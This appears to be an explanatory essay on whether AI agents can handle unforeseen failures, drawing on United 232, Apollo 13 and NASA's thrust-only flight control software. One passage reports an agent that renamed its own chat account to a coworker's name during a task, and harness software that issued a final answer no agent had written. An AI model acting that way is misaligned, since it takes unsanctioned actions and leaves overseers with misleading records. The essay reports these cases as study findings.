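# Can AI agents reason their way through failures outside their design envelope?

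## What makes an unforeseen failure hard to handle

The designers of an airliner, a power station or a large computer service list the failures it might suffer and prepare a response to each, such as a spare part that takes over or a checklist for the crew. The conditions and failures on that list, together with their tested responses, make up the system's design envelope. An out-of-envelope failure is one for which nobody has prepared a response. In July 1989, the crew of United Airlines Flight 232 lost all three hydraulic systems that move the airliner's controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had all thought this too unlikely to need a procedure, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990).

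When that happens, someone has to work out a response on the spot. So far, people have nearly always done this, and whether an AI agent could do it is a newer question. An agent here is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, and sees the result of each action before taking the next.

### Faults, symptoms and diagnoses

A fault is what is broken, and a symptom is what the instruments or outputs show because of it. Most of the difficulty lies in working out the fault from its symptoms. *Robust Operative Diagnosis as Problem Solving in a Hypothesis Space* (Abbott, 1988) describes Draphys, a NASA program Abbott built to diagnose aircraft engines in flight. Suppose the reading for the engine's fan speed goes wrong. The fan may have failed, or only its sensor. Each of these is a diagnosis, meaning a statement of which parts are broken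 that fits everything observed so far. Then the reading for the compressor behind the fan goes wrong too. A failed fan sensor would not disturb the compressor, so Draphys drops that explanation and keeps the fan failure.

A mechanic in a workshop wants to know which part to replace, but Abbott pointed out that the aim in flight is to keep operating safely, so the crew needs to know what still works at least as much as what broke. The damage also spreads while they think, and they can run few tests because switching something off to see what happens may endanger the aircraft.

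An unforeseen failure is harder to handle when the system has no safe state, a condition in which it can wait without further harm while people work on the problem. A car can pull over, but an airliner in flight has only until its fuel runs out.

### Why every envelope has an edge

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines the term as an accident that a nuclear plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect public health and safety. The agency's entry *Beyond design-basis accidents* covers accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they were "judged to be too unlikely".

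Aviation has a numerical standard for "too unlikely". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, requires that a failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane, have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. No single failure may cause such a condition. The limits are looser for less severe conditions, at about one in ten million per flight hour for a "hazardous" condition and one in a hundred thousand for a "major" one.

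Designers reach numbers like one in a billion largely by multiplying probabilities. If three backup systems each have a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. But if a single event that disables all three, such as an engine bursting next to them, happens once in ten million hours, the true chance of losing them all is about a hundred times higher than calculated. This is called a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that the design treats as independent. The FAA tells designers to search for such causes, but they can only include the ones they think of in their calculations.

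Designers leave out some failures because they calculate that these are too rare, and others because they cannot imagine them. In practice, the two reasons are hard to separate. Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the “Design-Basis Event”* (2012), a legal commentary on the US review that followed the Fukushima disaster, notes that the plant's planners chose too optimistic a design tsunami and did not make full use of the historical record. The planner of New Orleans' flood defences excluded some real hurricanes as outliers. Records of past events existed in both cases, so the planners did not need more imagination. Engineering X, a safety programme linked to Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, likewise says that the relevant knowledge often exists but goes unrecognised.

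Engineers do extend the design envelope, usually after an accident. *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events* (Liu, 2025) recounts that loss-of-coolant accidents became a critical design consideration after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But engineers cannot extend the envelope to cover every failure. The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for highly integrated systems, because nobody can determine all the states such a system could be in.

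### Noticing, diagnosing, staying alive, recovering

Handling an out-of-envelope failure involves four stages: noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing it, keeping the system alive in the meantime, and recovering. These stages require different skills, and an agent that succeeds at one often fails at the next.

Agents can notice an error and still fail to correct it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed it. The lack of successful corrections is weaker evidence than it seems, because runs in which the agents recovered and succeeded would not have been in the sample.

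Recovery without a diagnosis is common and often sensible. Pilots told Abbott that if they knew an engine's compressor had failed but not how, they would shut the engine down. If they knew it was only an eroded blade, they might reduce the throttle instead. Shutting the engine down loses some thrust, but pilots can choose it without knowing how the compressor failed.

Software engineers do something similar. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, a report in which operators and researchers analyzed real outages, describes a team whose system for building and testing code kept stalling. Restarts helped for a while, then stopped working. The team suspected the outside service that carried the system's messages, although the provider said it was healthy. They moved to a new copy of the service and cleared the backlog, and the stalling stopped. The provider never sent feedback that could have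 confirmed the diagnosis.

A failure can also be easy to diagnose but hard to repair. A crew may know that it has lost its hydraulic fluid but have no way to replace it. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to get information from a coworker named Alex Turner over an office chat system. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would have cleared the false belief but left the account renamed. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

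Keeping the system running competes with finding out what is wrong. *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) follows a hydraulic leak during a space shuttle's ascent. Controllers calculated that the leak was slower than a preset limit for aborting, so the ascent continued. They then had to protect the leaking unit and also learn more about it, and these aims conflicted. They changed the order in which the crew would shut down the shuttle's auxiliary power units so that the shutdown itself would yield information. A fault that spreads also produces more alarms to read and more people to inform, so the workload peaks when the crew is least able to handle it.

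### Four kinds of novelty

"Unforeseen" covers failures that have little in common, and a method that copes with one kind may be useless against another.

The mildest kind of unforeseen failure has a new cause but familiar effects. In one of the accidents Abbott used to test Draphys, an engine took in a huge amount of water in a rainstorm and failed. Draphys could not diagnose the failure because its model could not represent a fault that enters with the incoming air. But a pilot who has a procedure for engine failure can begin following it without knowing why the engine failed.

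Unplanned combinations of known faults are harder to handle, mainly because there are so many of these combinations. Draphys had a model of about 40 components, which allows 40 single faults, 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Nobody writes a checklist for every combination, and a checklist for one fault tends to assume that the rest of the machine works. As built, Draphys did not handle several independent faults at once.

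A failure can also involve an interaction missing from everyone's model of the system. Suppose a fan blade snaps off and cuts a hydraulic line in the wing. A dependency diagram shows no link between the fan and the hydraulics, so even careful reasoning from it will not connect the two symptoms. Abbott had to give Draphys a second model showing which parts are next to each other. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, writing from Google in *STPA for Software Systems* (2025), say that most of the software outages nobody is looking for come from complex interactions, even when everything works to specification. The way companies divide large services makes these failures harder to handle. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps* (2026), an engineer's essay, explains that each engineer needs to understand only one piece and its connections, an arrangement that breaks down when a failure crosses the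 boundaries between pieces.

Finally, the part that does the reasoning can itself fail. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one agent team, the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Better reasoning would not have helped, because the coordinating agent was no longer running.

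### Diagnosing the system one depends on

A crew or an agent that diagnoses its own system has to use that system's instruments, power and software, any of which may have failed.

An unforeseen failure can disable the tools people need to investigate and repair it. The STELLA report describes a server so slow that even the command for listing files took minutes. The engineers checked that server and its neighbours and found nothing unusual. The cause was downstream, in a program called Logstash that was failing to process the server's logs, so the logs backed up. The server also ran a tool that wrote every command an operator typed to those same logs, so the backlog held up each command the engineers used to investigate. In the stalled-builds outage, the broken system was the tool the team normally used to make repairs, and they got through because they had set up a fallback beforehand. In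 another incident, the chat system failed during the response, and people switched to telephones.

An agent is more exposed to false readings than a pilot, who can also look out of the window. The agent knows the system only through telemetry (the logs, measurements and traces that a running system records about itself), and it may run on the same computer or network as the fault. Sound reasoning from a false reading still gives a false diagnosis. It helps to have a second source of information that the same fault cannot affect, but someone has to install it before the emergency.

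### When to act on an uncertain diagnosis

Suppose the agent has a diagnosis that is probably right. Should it act? Medicine has a rule for this, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Let *p* be the probability that the diagnosis is right. Compared with waiting, acting gains *G* if it is right and costs *H* if it is wrong. On average, then, acting beats waiting when

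*pG* − (1 − *p*)*H* > 0, which rearranges to *p* > *H*/(*G* + *H*).

If a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, *H* is 9*G* and the threshold is 0.9, so the agent should hold off unless it is more than 90% sure. Now suppose the agent can easily undo the action, such as switching to a backup, and a mistake would do only as much harm as success would do good. Then *H* equals *G* and the threshold falls to 0.5. Reversible actions are attractive in a strange emergency because the agent can take them with less certainty.

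That assumes waiting does no harm, which is rarely true in an emergency. If the fault keeps doing damage *D* that the right action would stop, then *D* adds to the gain from that action, and the threshold becomes *H*/(*G* + *D* + *H*). With *G* = 1, *H* = 9 and *D* = 8, it drops from 0.9 to 0.5. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes doctors reasoning this way. They may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy. Sometimes delay does an amount of harm *W* whatever the fault is, and any action would stop that harm. The threshold is then (*H* − *W*)/(*G* + *H*), and once *W* reaches *H*, the best available guess is good enough to act on.

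Waiting can also allow time to gather information. The simple rule applies when no further test is available. When a test is available, *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and investigates in between. A safe state widens that middle range because delay does less harm.

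Estimating *p* is hard because nobody has frequency data for a failure that has never happened, and the true cause may not be on the list of candidates. An agent that reports 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time will clear the 0.9 threshold and do harm. Sometimes the agent can be confident in an action without being confident in any one diagnosis, because the probabilities of all the candidate diagnoses that call for that action add up. This is why Abbott's pilots could shut down an engine without determining what had gone wrong inside it.

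### What would count as evidence

Famous rescues show that improvisation is possible, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate, because people retell the ones that ended well. Ten celebrated rescues might come from twelve attempts or from a thousand. A good outcome also doesn't show how much of it was due to skill. When the NTSB had qualified pilots fly a simulator with Flight 232's damage, landing at a chosen point and speed was "a highly random event". The 95 runs above can't be used to estimate a success rate either, because they come from a collection of failures. A human baseline isn't readily available, since the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors.

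Better evidence would come from a set of trials fixed in advance, with every attempt counted. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for testing agents, sets sensible conditions for including a task: a reference solution must succeed, doing nothing must fail, and a separate reviewer must check for shortcuts and leaked answers. When an agent fails, the method checks whether it repeats the error on new tasks.

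A test of out-of-envelope failures also has to use failures that are new to the system, which is difficult to arrange. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) introduces *AgentErrata*, a collection of agent failures produced by injecting faults according to a list of known types. It covers that list well but gives no information about other kinds of failure. Abbott came closer to testing on new failures by holding back four of her eight accidents from the design of Draphys. Draphys succeeded on seven of the eight, but she counted a success whenever the right component was among the candidates, and sometimes there were four candidates.

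ProbeAgent's condition that doing nothing must fail in every trial needs loosening here. Under that condition, an agent that always intervenes is never penalized for acting too hastily. Some trials should be false alarms, or faults that pass by themselves, where the right response is to leave the system alone.

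## United 232: steering an airliner with its engines

After Flight 232 crashed, investigators had other pilots fly a simulator with the same damage, and NASA later wrote software for the same emergency. We can therefore compare what a surprised crew managed in 44 minutes with what other pilots managed when they knew what was coming, and with what a computer managed once engineers had defined the problem for it.

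### From the bang to the runway

The aircraft was a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, which has an engine under each wing and a third in the tail. On 19 July 1989 it was cruising at 37,000 feet from Denver to Chicago with 296 people on board. At 3:16 p.m. the crew heard a loud bang and felt the plane shudder. The disk that holds the fan blades at the front of the tail engine had burst.

The crew saw from their instruments that the tail engine had failed, and the captain, Alfred Haynes, called for the engine shutdown checklist. While working through it, the flight engineer, Dudley Dvorak, noticed that the hydraulic pressure and fluid gauges read zero. The first officer, William Records, said he could not control the aircraft, which was entering a descending right turn. Haynes took over, but the aircraft did not respond to him either. He then reduced the left engine's thrust, and the wings began to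 level.

The crew also tried the designers' remedy for lost hydraulic pressure, lowering a small generator into the airstream to drive a backup pump. The pump had no effect because there was no fluid left.

At 3:20 the crew asked air traffic control for the nearest airport. The controllers first suggested Des Moines, then Sioux City, because the aircraft was already drifting that way. At 3:27 the crew explained the problem to United's maintenance centre in San Francisco. The experts there could tell them nothing new, and Dvorak reported to Haynes, "he's not telling me anything." At 3:45, almost half an hour after the failure, United was still gathering its engineers to listen in. At 3:54 the airline's dispatcher passed on a question about landing at Lincoln, Nebraska, instead. The crew never answered, and the aircraft was on the ground six minutes later.

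More useful help came from Dennis Fitch, an off-duty United pilot in first class who trained and tested DC-10 crews. He offered to help through a flight attendant and reached the cockpit at about 3:29. Haynes sent him back to look at the wings through the cabin windows. Fitch reported that the control surfaces looked undamaged but were not moving, which independently confirmed the gauge readings. Haynes then put him in charge of the throttles so the two pilots could keep trying the ordinary controls.

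About 15 minutes later Dvorak went to look at the tail and saw damage on both sides. "That's what I thought," said Haynes. The damage and the vibration convinced the crew that the structure might not hold, so they decided to land as soon as they could instead of staying in the air to practise.

The controllers planned for the crew to land on a 9,000-foot runway. The aircraft kept pulling to the right and was hard to turn left, and it came out of its last turn facing a different runway, which was 6,600 feet long and closed. Haynes chose to continue towards it, and the airport moved its emergency equipment out of the way.

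The flaps and slats, which let an airliner fly slowly, had stayed retracted. Over the last 20 seconds the aircraft averaged 215 knots and sank at 1,620 feet per minute. At about 100 feet the nose began to pitch down and the right wing dropped. Haynes called for the throttles to be closed. Fitch replied, "I can't pull'em off or we'll lose it", because uneven thrust was the only thing holding the wings level. The right wingtip hit first, at the start of the runway and slightly left of the centreline. The aircraft skidded, turned over, broke up and caught fire.

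The crash killed 112 people, including a passenger who died of his injuries a month later, and 184 survived. Rescuers on the ground saved some of the survivors. The airport had held a mass-casualty exercise in 1987, and its emergency services had nearly half an hour's warning. Smoke still killed 35 people who had survived the impact.

### Why nobody had prepared for it

The DC-10's designers had planned for hydraulic failures. Any one of the three hydraulic systems was enough to fly and land the aircraft, and the pipes ran along separate routes so that damage in one place would not cut them all. Crews used the simulator to practise flying with two systems lost. But the aircraft had no mechanical backup that would let pilots move the control surfaces by muscle power, so they needed at least one hydraulic system to keep working.

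The burst disk disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. Fragments cut the pipes of two systems in the right half of the tailplane. The third system failed because its pumps were mounted on the engine that had come apart. A diagnosis program that treated the three failures as independent and multiplied their probabilities would have rated this common-cause failure nearly impossible.

Engineers had good reason to expect that engines would sometimes throw out fragments. The NTSB found records of 203 such events on airliners between 1976 and 1983, and about one in eight did significant or severe damage to the aircraft. In 1981 the tail engine on a Lockheed L-1011 shed its fan and disabled three of the aircraft's four hydraulic systems, and the crew landed safely using the fourth.

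Jim Burnett, a Board member, dissented from his colleagues' statement of the cause. He argued that the accident had been foreseeable, though unlikely, and that neither Douglas, the manufacturer, nor the FAA had been entitled to dismiss it. He pointed to how readily Douglas found a remedy afterwards. The remedy was a valve in one hydraulic system, just ahead of the tail, that closes automatically when the fluid runs low. If the tail is torn open, the valve keeps the fluid ahead of it from escaping, and the crew keep partial control. In July 1990 the FAA ordered airlines to fit the valve to every DC-10.

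Burnett was arguing with hindsight, but his argument is hard to dismiss. The engineers knew that disks burst and that the fragments flew far, but they had underestimated how the fragments would spread and how much energy they would carry.

### How thrust steers an aircraft

An aircraft in steady flight has one speed, its trim speed, at which the wings and tail produce just enough lift to carry its weight. Pilots normally change this speed by moving surfaces on the tail. On Flight 232 those surfaces no longer moved, so the crew could not choose their speed. Adding power made the aircraft climb and then settle back to roughly the same speed, while reducing power made it descend at that speed.

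Any disturbance, such as a gust or a throttle movement, also set off a slow oscillation called the phugoid. When the aircraft is too slow, its wings produce too little lift to hold it up, so it descends and picks up speed. It overshoots the trim speed, the extra lift carries it up again, and the climb slows it down. Every aircraft has this tendency, but a pilot with a working elevator damps it without noticing.

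A textbook calculation gives the period. Call the trim speed *V*, the acceleration of gravity *g*, and the aircraft's small excess over its trim speed *u*. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the excess speed produces an upward acceleration of about 2*gu*/*V*. If thrust and drag cancel, the aircraft can gain speed only by losing height, and at a height *h* above its average path the excess is *u* = −*gh*/*V*. Substituting this into the first expression gives an upward acceleration of −2*g*²*h*/*V*². That is the equation of a weight bouncing on a spring, and one complete bounce takes

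*T* = π√2 × *V*/*g*.

At 215 knots, or 110.6 metres per second, the formula gives a period *T* of about 50 seconds. The NTSB put the period at about 60 seconds. Some of the difference may come from the airspeed indicator, which reads low in thin air. An indicated 215 knots at 9,000 feet is a true speed of roughly 245 knots. At that speed, the formula gives 57 seconds.

By the same equations, if the speed swings ten knots either side of 215, the aircraft rises and falls about 190 feet either side of its average path. At the steepest point of the swing, it descends about 1,400 feet per minute faster than average. Even a swing this small could therefore make a crew with the right average descent hit the runway hard, if they arrived at the wrong point in the cycle.

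Pilots can damp the phugoid with the throttles if they get the timing right. The wing engines hang below the aircraft's centre of gravity, so extra thrust tips the nose up. The pilot has to add power just as the nose starts to fall and reduce it as soon as the nose starts to rise. On United 232, however, a manoeuvre made with thrust took as long as 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect. Each phugoid cycle lasted 50 or 60 seconds, and a correction that arrives half a cycle late enlarges the swing. The delay also meant that the crew could no longer fully correct anything in the final half-minute.

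The crew used the same two levers to turn. More thrust on the right engine swings the nose to the left, and because the wings are swept back and angled upwards, the aircraft then rolls left and turns. The damage to Flight 232 made it pull constantly to the right, so the right engine needed much more thrust than the left to keep the aircraft straight. Fitch kept one hand on each throttle because he could never move them together. Adjusting thrust to control the descent risked upsetting the roll, and correcting the roll could start the nose swinging again.

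### What other pilots could do with the same damage

The NTSB wanted to know whether crews could learn to do this. Investigators programmed a DC-10 simulator to behave like the damaged aircraft and checked it against the flight recorder data. The qualified DC-10 pilots they asked to fly it included airline captains, instructors who tested other pilots, and the manufacturer's test pilots.

These pilots had a large advantage over Haynes's crew because they knew what had failed and which controls still worked. They could usually control one variable, such as the touchdown point, direction or rate of descent, but controlling all of them at once was virtually impossible. The investigators concluded that no training exercise could teach the landing and that the aircraft, though flyable, "could not have been successfully landed on a runway".

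That last judgement is stronger than the study supports. The investigators described the results in words, without giving the number of attempts or successes, and they tested only this one pattern of damage. The results show that no pilot could reliably land an aircraft damaged this way. They also suggest that what happened at Sioux City was partly luck, both that the aircraft reached the start of a runway and that its wing dropped at the last moment.

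The study did produce some advice on flying without hydraulics, which Douglas sent to every DC-10 operator in April 1990 in a letter that the NTSB reprinted. Douglas explained the throttle timing and recommended a long, shallow approach. It warned that the nose tends to drop near the ground, as Haynes remembered it doing, and advised pilots to aim further down the runway to allow for this. It also suggested moving fuel. A crew may be able to balance the aircraft by pumping fuel from one wing to the other, so that both engines can run at the same setting. They can also shift the centre of gravity backwards by moving fuel out of the central tank, which lowers the trim speed and so the landing speed.

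Within nine months, engineers had written a method for handling a failure that previously had none. Unlike United's own engineers, who were listening by radio and had only minutes to help, they had a simulator, the flight recorder's data and time to work.

The crew was prepared in one respect, because United had trained its pilots for a decade in cockpit resource management, which teaches crews to share work and speak up. The NTSB saw the four men's teamwork as evidence of the training's value. Haynes accepted a stranger's help within seconds and gave him the most important job in the cockpit, which no checklist for a particular failure would have told him to do.

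### Other crews that lost their controls

NASA's engineers collected other cases in which crews had lost their flight controls. The worst was Japan Air Lines Flight 123, a Boeing 747 that lost all four hydraulic systems in August 1985. A faulty repair to the bulkhead at the back of the cabin gave way, and the escaping air wrecked the tail. The crew tried to steer with uneven thrust, as Haynes would four years later, but the aircraft hit a mountain and 520 of the 524 people on board died.

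In November 2003, a missile struck the wing of an Airbus A300 cargo aircraft that had just left Baghdad, and the aircraft lost all hydraulic pressure. The three men on board steered it back to the airport with its two engines and landed safely.

Crews that kept even one hydraulic system fared much better, so most of the danger lies in losing the last one. Besides the L-1011 of 1981, the NTSB described a Boeing 747 that lost three of its four systems when it hit a lighting structure while taking off from San Francisco in 1971. It also landed safely.

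Of the three airliners that lost all hydraulic power, one landed intact, one reached a runway and broke up, and one hit a mountain. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the damage differed greatly. The 747 had also lost most of its tail fin, which keeps an aircraft pointing forwards, so its crew faced a harder task than the others. The Baghdad crew flew 14 years after Sioux City, when steering by thrust was no longer a new idea.

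### Giving the throttles to a computer

The simulator pilots struggled with a task that suits a computer well. It requires constant small, accurately timed adjustments to two levers that each affect everything else. NASA's propulsion-controlled aircraft project set out to have software do this.

*Flight testing a propulsion-controlled aircraft emergency flight control system on an F-15* describes the engineers' first tests, flown in a fighter at NASA's Dryden research centre with all the control surfaces locked. Pilots first tried to fly approaches by moving the throttles themselves, and failed. With the software on, they gave commands through thumbwheels while the computer set the throttles, and the aircraft could land safely. These approaches are the most direct comparison available between manual and computer control of the throttles, because the aircraft and the surviving controls were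 the same in both cases. The software also recovered the F-15 from a severe upset, in which an aircraft is far outside its normal attitude.

In 1995 NASA flew the software on an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, which has the same arrangement of three engines. It works as a feedback loop. The pilot dials in a direction and an angle of climb or descent. The computer measures the angle that the aircraft is really flying and adjusts the thrust of the engines together. In a simplified form, the rule is

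change in thrust = *a* × (wanted angle − actual angle) − *b* × (rate at which the angle is changing),

where *a* and *b* are numbers that the engineers choose. The first term brings the aircraft to the path the pilot asked for. The second damps the phugoid. When the nose is falling the rate is negative, so the rule adds power, and when the nose is rising it takes power off. Douglas had told pilots to do exactly this by hand. A similar rule for direction sets the difference in thrust between the left and right engines.

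The MD-11 tests took 25 flight hours. In smooth air, the software held the flight path to within half a degree of what the pilot had asked for. In one test, the crew switched off all the hydraulics and the software controlled the aircraft for 25 minutes. NASA also invited 16 pilots to try an approach in which the software followed the runway's radio guidance beams, and all 16 succeeded the first time. These approaches did not include the last few seconds of a landing, when Flight 232's landing went wrong.

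The engineers wrongly predicted how the trim speed would change when the hydraulics went off and the control surfaces began to float in the airflow. The control loop could tolerate this error because it corrects the aircraft's actual path and does not need an accurate forecast. But it could not have corrected the speed itself. If the trim speed had been much too high, the software would have guided the aircraft precisely along its path to a dangerously fast landing.

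The tests were easier than the real emergency in other ways. The MD-11 had no holes in its tail and did not pull to one side, and its crew could switch the hydraulics back on if anything went wrong. The software also needs working sensors and computers, and working engines on both sides.

No airliner is known to have entered service with it. The MD-11 did get the automatic valve that Douglas devised after Sioux City, which makes a total loss of control less likely.

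### Having the idea and carrying it out

Flight 232's crew first had to realise that the engines could replace the flight controls, and then had to fly that way well enough to land.

Haynes levelled the wings with the left throttle soon after the failure, though no procedure suggested it. The Japan Air Lines crew had also used uneven thrust in their own emergency. Experienced pilots know that uneven thrust turns an aircraft, because they train to correct this turn when one engine fails. Haynes's insight was to use the turn to control the aircraft.

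People who retell the story often say that Fitch had practised flying on throttles alone in a simulator after reading about the Japanese crash. If he had, the crew improvised less than it seems. The NTSB's summary of his career lists his flying hours, ratings and training courses but no such practice, so the claim remains unconfirmed. The claim matters more to the second task than to the first, because Haynes had already used thrust to stop the roll when Fitch reached the cockpit, 13 minutes after the failure.

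Nearly everyone who attempted the second task by hand failed, including test pilots who knew exactly what to do. Software did it well, but engineers had already done the first task by specifying which controls were gone, which remained and what to aim for. An AI agent in Haynes's place might have proposed steering by thrust and still crashed, unless it also had a control loop like NASA's to fly the plane.

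Such a loop has to exist before the emergency, but NASA's software does not depend on why the controls stopped working. A burst disk, a failed bulkhead and a missile all leave the aircraft in much the same condition, with engines running and control surfaces that will not move. Engineers who had dismissed those causes, or could not have listed them in advance, could still have prepared for their shared effect.

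## Apollo 13 and Qantas 32: working out what still functions

The crew of United 232 had 44 minutes and got little help from the ground. The people handling the emergencies on Apollo 13 in April 1970 and Qantas Flight 32 in November 2010 had more time and more help, and everyone on board survived. Each emergency began with an explosion that damaged many systems at once. Both crews then had to decide which of many strange readings to believe.

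### Apollo 13's first hour

Apollo 13 was carrying Jim Lovell, Jack Swigert and Fred Haise to the Moon. They lived in the command module, the only part that could survive re-entry. The service module behind it held the main engine, the oxygen tanks and three fuel cells, which made electricity from oxygen and hydrogen. The lunar module, built for the landing, was docked to the front and had its own engines, batteries and oxygen.

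About 330,000 kilometres from Earth, Swigert switched on fans to stir the oxygen tanks, and tank 2 exploded. *Day 3, part 2* (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2015), an annotated transcript of exchanges among the crew and flight controllers, traces the cause to work on the launch pad. Technicians had run the tank's heaters for eight hours to empty it. The thermostats that should have cut the power had welded shut, and the heat ruined the insulation on the wires inside. One technician was reportedly assigned to make sure the temperature stayed below 80°F, but the gauge could not show anything higher.

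About a minute after the explosion, Sy Liebergot, the controller responsible for the spacecraft's electricity and oxygen, reported "instrumentation funnies". He had good reasons to suspect the instruments. Tank 2's quantity gauge had already failed that day, and other sensors had given false readings during the flight. The main antenna had given trouble earlier and had changed its beam width at the moment of the bang, so an electrical fault there might have explained some of the odd data. The low-voltage alarm had also cleared within seconds.

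The voltage recovery was misleading. The shock had probably closed the valves that fed oxygen to two of the fuel cells, but the pipes beyond the valves held enough oxygen to run the cells for another three minutes. The closed-valve indicator didn't warn the crew because it worked only if a cell's oxygen and hydrogen valves had both closed, and the hydrogen valves were still open.

When the oxygen in the pipes ran out, both cells failed and one of the two main electrical circuits went dead. The controllers thought the cells might have become disconnected and asked the crew to reconnect them. Haise tried, and reported that neither cell was drawing any oxygen or hydrogen. Gene Kranz, the flight director, was still asking his team, "Are we looking at instrumentation or have we got a real problem?"

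Fourteen minutes after the explosion, Lovell looked out of the hatch window and saw gas escaping into space, which a faulty sensor could not have caused. Controllers tracking the spacecraft from Earth could also see it drifting off its path as the escaping gas pushed it.

Lovell's sighting did not show what was leaking. Tank 2's quantity gauge now read zero, but Liebergot knew that its sensor had lost power, so he could not use the reading to judge how much oxygen was left. Half an hour after the explosion, the crew connected that sensor and the tank's temperature sensor to a working circuit, and the new readings indicated that the tank really was empty.

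Tank 1 was leaking too. Forty-eight minutes after the explosion, when the tank's pressure was down to about a third of normal, Liebergot told Kranz that they should think about moving into the lunar module. Two minutes later Kranz asked for the minimum power that would keep the crew alive there. The recordings show that the controllers took most of an hour to accept that they were losing the oxygen, although NASA later reported that controllers and crew needed only "a short period" to separate false indications from real ones.

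The delay probably did little harm. However quickly the controllers had understood the failure, they could not have repaired it.

### Shutting down the fuel cells

Liebergot then suggested that an oxygen line had burst in fuel cell 3 and that tank 1 was emptying through it. If so, closing the cell's valves would save the remaining oxygen. But the crew could not restart a fuel cell in flight after closing its valves, and the mission rules did not allow a lunar landing with only two working cells. When told to close the valves, Haise asked whether he had heard correctly. The crew closed them 66 minutes after the explosion, but the oxygen pressure kept falling.

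Glynn Lunney, who had just relieved Kranz, had to decide whether to do the same to fuel cell 1. He asked his controllers whether the pressure reading could be wrong and whether any other data supported it. They found that the tank's temperature was falling too, as it would in a tank losing gas, and Lovell read a similar pressure from his own gauge. The crew closed the second set of valves, again with no effect. Liebergot's theory was wrong because the explosion had damaged tank 1's plumbing.

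Acting on the theory was still reasonable by the threshold rule. Neither cell was producing power, so the controllers were giving up very little for a chance to save the oxygen. They had also tried a reversible step first, disconnecting the two cells from their circuits one at a time to see whether the readings changed.

Another attempted remedy may have made things slightly worse. The controllers had the crew switch on the heaters in tank 1 to raise its pressure, but Woods and colleagues point out that this would have made a leaking tank empty faster.

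Some of the controllers' most useful actions did not depend on any theory about the leak. Before trying to stop it, they had the crew seal off a small oxygen tank in the command module and disconnect one of the module's batteries, because the crew would need both for re-entry whatever had happened in the service module.

### Making the canisters fit

The lunar module had enough oxygen to get three men home, but not enough of the lithium hydroxide canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin air. The command module had plenty of canisters, but they were a different shape and did not fit the lunar module's sockets.

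Engineers at NASA's centre in Houston designed an adapter from materials the crew had on board. The crew taped a plastic bag over a command module canister, using stiff cards from their flight documents to stop the bag from collapsing. They then sealed one of the lunar module's air hoses into the bag so that the lunar module's fans could pull cabin air through the canister.

The engineers tested the adapter in simulators on the ground, including in a pressure chamber, before the flight controllers accepted it. The crew waited until about 38 hours after the explosion to install theirs, to get as much use as possible from the lunar module's own canisters. By then, the carbon dioxide pressure had reached 8 millimetres of mercury. It soon fell to 0.1, so the crew could see from the gauge that the adapter worked. When the pressure had risen to 1.8 about 20 hours later, the engineers sent instructions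 for adding more canisters, and it stayed below 2 for the rest of the flight.

If the adapter had failed, the crew could have turned on the command module's own air system, but that would have used power they wanted to save.

### Restarting the command module

Less than three hours after the explosion, the crew switched the command module off completely to save its batteries for re-entry. They had to restart it more than three days later, when it was far colder than its designers had expected.

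The Apollo 13 controllers and crew first had to get the spacecraft into a known condition. So much had happened so quickly that nobody knew how all its switches were set. The controllers listed the correct position of every switch and circuit breaker, and the crew went through the list.

Next they tested the main circuit that had gone dead, in case it contained a short circuit that would waste battery power or do more damage when they switched it on. The controllers wrote a 12-step test using one battery and told the crew what each display should show. The test found no short circuit.

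The engineers also worried that the motor-driven switches between the batteries and the main circuits might not work in the cold. They could not prove this would happen, but they had the crew close the switches early so that the crew could then connect and disconnect the batteries with circuit breakers.

The last problem was power. In the first plan, the crew would start the command module two hours before re-entry and use all 98 amp-hours left in its batteries. Reviewers thought this would rush them and leave almost no time for surprises. The revised plan began six and a half hours before re-entry and needed 115 amp-hours, including 23 reserved for after splashdown. To make up the difference, the crew charged the command module's batteries from the lunar module's, through a cable that normally carried power the other way. This added 18 amp-hours, for a total of about 116.

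Kranz's team stopped working shifts in the control room to write the restart plan. Backup astronauts tested and timed the steps in simulators in Houston and at the Kennedy Space Center, because starting too early would drain the batteries and starting too late would leave the crew too little time to finish before re-entry. The work took about two days, and the controllers read the plan to the crew roughly a day before the crew needed it.

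The rehearsals did not catch everything. As the crew prepared for re-entry, a steering display in the lunar module gave an odd reading. They suspected a computer fault and made the last course correction by hand. Investigators later found that the computer was working properly and the start-up procedure had caused the reading. It had not appeared in the simulators because engineers could not start them in quite the same condition as the real spacecraft.

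### What NASA had studied before the flight

NASA had worked out much of the rescue in advance. According to Woods and colleagues, since at least 1963 planners had considered using the lunar module's engine to push both spacecraft. By August 1968 they had described in detail how a crew could use the module as a lifeboat on the way home from the Moon, but Apollo 13 was still about a day from reaching the Moon.

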